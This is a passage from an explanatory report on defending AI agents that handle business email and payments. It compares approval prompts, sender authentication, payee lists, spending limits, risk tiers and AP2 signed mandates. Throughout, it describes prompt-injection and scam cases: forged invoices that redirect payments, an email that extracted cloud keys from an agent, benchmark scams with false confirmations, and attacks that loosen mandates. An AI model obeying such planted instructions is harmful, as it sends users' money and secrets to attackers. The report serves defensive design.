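|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
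| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When people had more information, they approved fewer harmful requests, but they also took longer and refused a few more legitimate ones. The benefit of reorganising the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each layout.

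Even with the best prompt, participants approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, and the rate could well be higher in ordinary work. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably kept people alert. An owner who sees one forged invoice a year has much less reason to study each prompt. A clear layout can also make people overconfident. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, an interface helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also increased their false confidence.

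The fuller invoice prompt should be easier to judge than many of these requests, because the warning sign is a mismatch between two numbers on the same screen, but none of these studies tested that exact case.

### Who should carry the burden

Providers, who build the agents, and deployers, who set them up for a firm, should arguably carry more of the burden, even if users know most about their own invoices. Providers and deployers choose the payment policy, the default settings and what each prompt shows. A provider that adds the last account number to its prompts protects every customer, whereas a careful owner protects only one inbox.

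The studies of people give this view some support. Training at UC San Diego Health reduced failures by only 2%. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the full details and log approved harmful requests 22.5 percentage points less often than those who saw a short description. The settings are too different to compare the figures directly, but changing what the approval prompt shows looks more promising than training users. Czybik and colleagues still recommend training, but also want technical safeguards that limit the damage when someone makes a mistake.

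Giving users more settings is a poor substitute. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three designs, even the one in which they let through the most unrequested actions. A provider that cited its permission menu as proof that customers are in charge would be relying on a feeling that had little to do with how well participants were protected.

Providers could also test how well their products protect users who approve actions too readily. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the developers of Progent attacked their own system while simulating a user who approves everything. This useful worst case shows how much protection remains when the human check fails completely. Narisetty and colleagues propose measuring how often a defence requires endorsement and testing it against attackers who try to deceive the person giving it.

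There are good reasons not to move the whole burden to providers. A provider can't know whether the firm owes anyone £2,400. A provider that had to refund every payment on a forged invoice would probably block most delegated payments or ask the customer about each one several times. Customers who were sure of a refund would have less reason to phone their suppliers to check an invoice, and a dishonest customer could work with the forger and claim the money back.

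It seems fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled and could see. If the agent paid the forger under a loose policy without asking, most of the responsibility lies with whoever chose that policy. If the prompt showed only "Pay £2,400?", the designer had left out the new account number, which was the fact most likely to expose the fraud. An owner who saw the new number beside the old one and paid without phoning to check would bear a larger share. Even then, a deployer whose system shows the owner fifty such prompts a day should expect some to go unread.

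## Rules about senders, payees and amounts

The fuller approval prompt shows the account number from the email next to the one from the firm's last payment. Software can compare the two without the owner. A rule that holds any payment to an account the firm hasn't paid before would allow the supplier's real invoice and hold the forged copy, even though both emails have the same untrusted label.

The earlier argument that a policy must treat the two invoices alike applies only when none of the policy's lists names the right account. If one does, only one of the two payments matches it, so the verdicts can differ. Other facts from outside the message, such as which server sent it or what the supplier says on the phone, can help in the same way.

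### What a mail server can check

Anyone can put a false address in an email's "From" line. Three standards help the receiving server detect this. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Kitterman, 2014) describes how the owner of a domain, such as `supplier.example`, can authorise particular computers to send mail in its name. With DKIM, the sender adds a cryptographic signature that names a domain, and the receiving server checks the signature.

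A forger can pass both SPF and DKIM with their own domain and still show the supplier's address in the "From" line. DMARC therefore requires SPF or DKIM to pass for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The table assumes that every domain in the "From" line has published a DMARC record, because a message can't pass DMARC without one.

| Domain that passed SPF or DKIM | Domain in the "From" line | DMARC result |
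|---|---|---|
| `supplier.example` | `supplier.example` | Pass |
| `mail.supplier.example` | `supplier.example` | Pass, unless the owner requires an exact match |
| `forger.example` | `supplier.example` | Fail |
| `supplier-billing.example`, which the forger registered | `supplier-billing.example` | Pass |

The IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, published the current DMARC standard on 20 May 2026 (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). Domain owners can ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails the DMARC check, but receivers don't have to comply. Some legitimate mail also fails, so a policy of ignoring every failing message would lose some real invoices.

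A DMARC pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use. DMARC doesn't check the part of the address before the @ sign, the name displayed beside it, or whether the message is honest. The email that got cloud keys out of Varonis's agent came from a Gmail account in the team lead's name. It would probably have passed DMARC, because it really came from Gmail.

### Giving each sender limited authority

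Costa and colleagues suggest that DMARC could help decide which parts of an email to trust. Their integrity labels that list possible writers could then include the verified sender. Let *W*(*x*) be the set of possible writers of a value *x*, and let *A*(*a*) be the set of people whom the policy allows to supply a tool argument *a*. The policy accepts the value if

*W*(*x*) ⊆ *A*(*a*)

The small firm might set these permissions:

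| Argument | Who may supply it |
|---|---|
| Time of a proposed meeting | The owner, colleagues and known suppliers |
| Amount of an invoice | The owner and the supplier who is billing |
| A supplier's bank account | The owner |

A colleague's email could then propose a meeting but not change a bank account. FIDES can already apply different rules to different arguments. In one example from Costa and colleagues, a message's recipient has to come from a trusted context, but its text may draw on a web search.

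When the system combines two pieces of data, it labels the result with the writers of both. If the isolated model reads the supplier's invoice together with a stranger's email, the stranger becomes a possible writer of the model's answer, and the policy rejects any amount in that answer. The system would therefore need to process each invoice separately.

DMARC checks only domains, so it can't distinguish the firm's bookkeeper from one of its interns. The firm's own mail system would have to do that, for example by recording who logged in to send the message. Varonis warns that a compromised agent can send internal mail from a trusted company account. Any authority the firm gives to colleagues therefore extends to agents that send mail for them.

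Costa and colleagues didn't test labels based on verified senders, so their experiments don't show how many attacks such labels would stop or how much legitimate work they would block.

### Paying from the firm's own records

A payee list needs to contain account numbers, because the forged invoice has the supplier's name on it and would pass a check of names alone. With a complete list, the agent doesn't need the account number in the email at all. FIDES's restricted outputs could support a payment process like this:

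1. The isolated model reads the email and picks the supplier from the firm's list, or answers "none of these".
2. The policy endorses that choice.
3. The payment tool looks up the supplier's account in the firm's records.
4. The policy checks the amount, which still comes from the email, against a limit.

If the firm has 31 suppliers, the model chooses among 32 answers, which carry at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Even a forger who fully controls the choice can only make the firm pay one of its own suppliers. This would be a nuisance, but the forger would earn nothing unless they were one of those suppliers.

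This also fixes the weakness in the rule against paying the same invoice number twice, because the supplier gets the £2,400 whichever email the agent reads first.

A forger would then have a reason to attack the records, for instance by emailing new bank details and asking the firm to update them. The agent should therefore not be allowed to change an account number because of an email, even one from the supplier's verified address. The owner would have to confirm the change separately.

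The process would delay first invoices from new suppliers and payments to suppliers who really have changed banks. Costa and colleagues tested their policies on banking tasks without a payee list. With GPT-4o and no attack, turning the policies on reduced FIDES's completion rate from 65.0% to 52.5%. A payee list might let the agent again complete tasks in which the instruction to pay a known account comes from a file.

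### Four ways to send a false invoice

The forger could fake the supplier's address, register a domain that looks like the supplier's, or break into the supplier's mailbox. The supplier could also be dishonest and bill the firm for goods it never delivered. The table shows what happens if the firm requires a DMARC pass, pays only accounts in its records, or phones the supplier on a number it already has.

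| Attack | DMARC pass required | Account must match the records | Call to the stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged address | Stops it if the supplier's domain has a DMARC record | Stops it | Stops it |
| Look-alike domain | Lets it through | Stops it | Stops it |
| Hijacked mailbox | Lets it through | Stops it | Stops it unless the forger controls the phone too |
| Dishonest supplier | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through if the supplier stands by the bill |

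A list of known sender domains would catch the look-alike domain, since the firm has never dealt with it. Without such a list, a domain check can mislead, as Litvak found when phishing emails used the same domain for the sender and the link.

Paying only to the stored account number stops the first three attacks, because in each of them the forger needs the money to reach a new account. This rule protects against this fraud better than sender authentication does. It does not stop the dishonest supplier, who wants the money in the usual account and would confirm the bill over the phone.

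To catch the dishonest supplier, the firm needs to know what it ordered and received. Software can compare the invoice with a purchase order and a delivery record, and hold a bill for £2,900 if the order was for £2,400. But someone has to record the delivery correctly. If the supplier delivered shoddy goods in the right quantity, the records would match, and only someone who had inspected the goods could object.

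### Limits on amounts

A spending limit doesn't identify fraud, but it reduces what each fraud can cost. It should cover the running total as well as single payments, because a fraudster can ask for several small sums. One scripted attack in SEA, the benchmark by He and colleagues, shows the difference. The attacker poses as the user's mother and asks for these sums in turn:

$50 + $100 + $80 + $500 + $300 + $500 = $1,530

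A $500 limit per payment would allow all of these requests. A $200 limit on the total paid to new payees would stop the third, which would bring the total to $230, but the user would still lose the $150 already paid. The attacker also asks for a login, which no spending limit would protect.

He and colleagues didn't test either limit, so the calculation shows only how the rules would apply to one plan. An attacker who learned the limit could ask for less or spread the requests over several weeks. If the owner set the limit below £2,400, the supplier's ordinary invoice would need approval every time, while a limit of £10,000 would do little to reduce the loss from a forged one.

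### New recipients and tasks that start with outside mail

Varonis recommends that agents get human approval before writing to an address they haven't corresponded with, or never write to such addresses at all. If the agent had never written to the false team lead's Gmail address before, this rule would have stopped it from sending the cloud keys without approval. A similar rule for payments would send a payee's first invoice to the owner for approval.

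If the agent answers a stranger's question about opening hours, the stranger becomes a previous correspondent, which could undermine the rule for email. The policy should therefore keep separate records of whom the firm has written to, whom it has sent confidential files and whom it has paid. An attacker using a real supplier's hijacked mailbox still gets past all three checks, because the supplier is already in the records.

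Varonis also suggests limiting the data an agent can access according to what started the task. An agent handling an email from outside would have no general access to the customer database, but one acting on a direct request from the user could have it. This would have kept the agent from accessing the customer export in Varonis's test. But an agent also needs that database to answer a customer who emails about an order. A narrower permission could let it read only the verified sender's records.

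This limit wouldn't help with the forged invoice, since paying it requires no confidential data. For such cases, Varonis recommends human approval of all financial requests, which brings back approval fatigue. Varonis gives no figures for how well these rules stop attacks or how often they delay legitimate work.

### Confirming through a second channel

If the supplier's mailbox may be in the forger's hands, the owner needs another way to reach the supplier, such as the phone. The check is only as good as the separation between the two channels. If the person on the other end always answers truthfully unless the forger controls the line, then

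P(fraud passes) = P(forger controls the phone, given control of the mailbox)

This probability should be low if the phone number comes from the firm's own records. If it comes from the suspicious email, the forger chose it and the probability is 1. Replying to the email has the same flaw, because the forger reads the reply. The number on record can also be wrong if someone updated it from an earlier forged email, so changes to contact details need as much care as changes to bank accounts.

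SEA shows how agents behave when a check fails. At its third level, nobody answers the agent's calls, while at its fourth, accomplices answer and give false confirmation. The attacker knows the same amount about the user at both levels, so comparing them isolates the effect of the false confirmation. He et al. found that this effect varied between models. They also describe cases in which an agent contacted a relative, got a false confirmation and went ahead with more confidence.

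A fixed rule would have a clear advantage at the third level, where agents could still pay when nobody answered but a payment tool that required confirmation would hold the money. At the fourth level the same tool would release it, because the accomplice had supplied the confirmation. The benchmark uses only text, so it doesn't test cloned voices, which could make phone calls less reliable.

Most models completed more than 86% of the honest requests in the study by He and colleagues, but they checked first and then completed the request in fewer than 28% of cases. The version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained to resist scams completed 87.5% of the honest requests, 77.5% after a check and 10% without one. Checking therefore doesn't have to stop much honest work when the people who can confirm a request are reachable. This result is encouraging for a fixed rule, but the study didn't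 test one, and real suppliers can't always be reached.

As with approval prompts, the payment tool should take the confirmation from a record of the call, not from the agent's own account.

### Three tiers of risk

An agent that required a phone call for every action would be useless, so its designer has to decide which actions need one. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers for CaMeL.

| Tier | Actions | Check |
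|---|---|---|
| Green | Reading public data or internal data marked as open, such as listing calendar events | A basic check of where data came from |
| Yellow | Changes within the user's own environment, such as moving a file to a shared folder | A light confirmation if any argument is untrusted |
| Red | Actions that are irreversible or visible outside, such as sending email or money | CaMeL's full checks and multi-factor approval |

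Both invoices fall in the red tier, so the tiers don't distinguish between them. The tiers only determine how much checking each payment gets. Multi-factor approval, which might combine a password with a code on a phone, confirms that the owner is the person approving, but not whose account will receive the money.

A more serious problem is that updating a supplier's account number in the firm's records might fall in the yellow tier and need only a light confirmation, because the change is within the user's own environment. Every later payment to that supplier depends on the number, so the firm should also put the records its payment rules rely on in the red tier.

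Tallam and Miller write that tiers of this kind keep over 90% of legitimate workflows while blocking all simulated attacks. They attribute this result to large evaluations of access control in the cloud and cite a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. It doesn't come from a test of their own tiers on agents. Their internal tests support only the short delay for screening a query and reductions of up to 50% in text processed and time taken. These reductions come from reusing plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary software. They also expect the tiers to reduce approval prompts, but give no measurement.

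### Signed payment mandates

The rules so far depend on the firm's own software to enforce them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives part of that job to the other parties to a payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes "mandates", which are signed records of what the user has authorised. When the user is present, a purchase works roughly as follows:

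1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payee, amount and means of payment.
3. A screen called the Trusted Surface shows both to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. No language model may run this screen.
4. The provider of the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
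5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart it signed and starts the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash of the signed checkout. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the price or the goods, so a mandate for one cart can't be used to pay for another.

The user can also sign limits in advance and be away when the agent pays, for example after asking it to buy shoes once they cost less than $100. The limits can cover the allowed payees, the amount of each payment, how often the agent may pay, the dates and the total budget. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant and card provider use ordinary code to check it against the limits. They should reject a payment to anyone who isn't on the user's list of allowed payees, even if a fraudster has completely deceived the agent.

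A total budget matters when payments recur. If the owner allows up to £2,400 a month for a year, the agent could spend 12 × £2,400 = £28,800. A total budget of £10,000 would stop that spending in the fifth month.

The initial version of AP2 supports payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments. It doesn't yet support bank transfers, the payment the invoice forger wants, but they are on the roadmap. AP2 would also need a way to check the receiving account. It currently describes a merchant by an identifier, a name and an optional website, and the forger can copy the name.

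The agent drafts the mandates, so an attacker can try to influence them before the user signs. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) analyses the protocol's second version, which Google released in April 2026. In one threat it describes, an attacker gets a looser list of allowed merchants into the mandate. If the user approves it without noticing, every signature is valid and every later check passes. Like any other approval prompt, the Trusted Surface helps only if the user reads it.

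*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested AP2 with prompt injections, similarly argues that mandates protect a payment's execution but not the reasoning that led to it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) proposes a defence for AP2 that addresses the same problem. Aviv and colleagues summarise work on the first version of AP2 in which malicious content changed a shopping agent's product rankings and caused user data to leak, despite signed mandates.

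Mandates also give limited protection against a dishonest merchant. The merchant signs the checkout and can try to overcharge or substitute goods within the user's limits. In a marketplace, the user may approve a mandate that names only the marketplace, while a seller the user never sees supplies the item and the price. The signed records could help in a dispute by showing what the user approved, but they can't show whether the delivered goods match the description.

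Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight of them as high in at least one kind of deployment. Manipulating the agent before the user signs scored 7.2 out of 10. That score is for an agent without further defences, and combines the technical severity of the attack with features of the agent, such as its autonomy. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own system and demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on it, along with countermeasures. Their study therefore has no figures from real use on how much fraud the mandates prevent or how many honest purchases the limits block.
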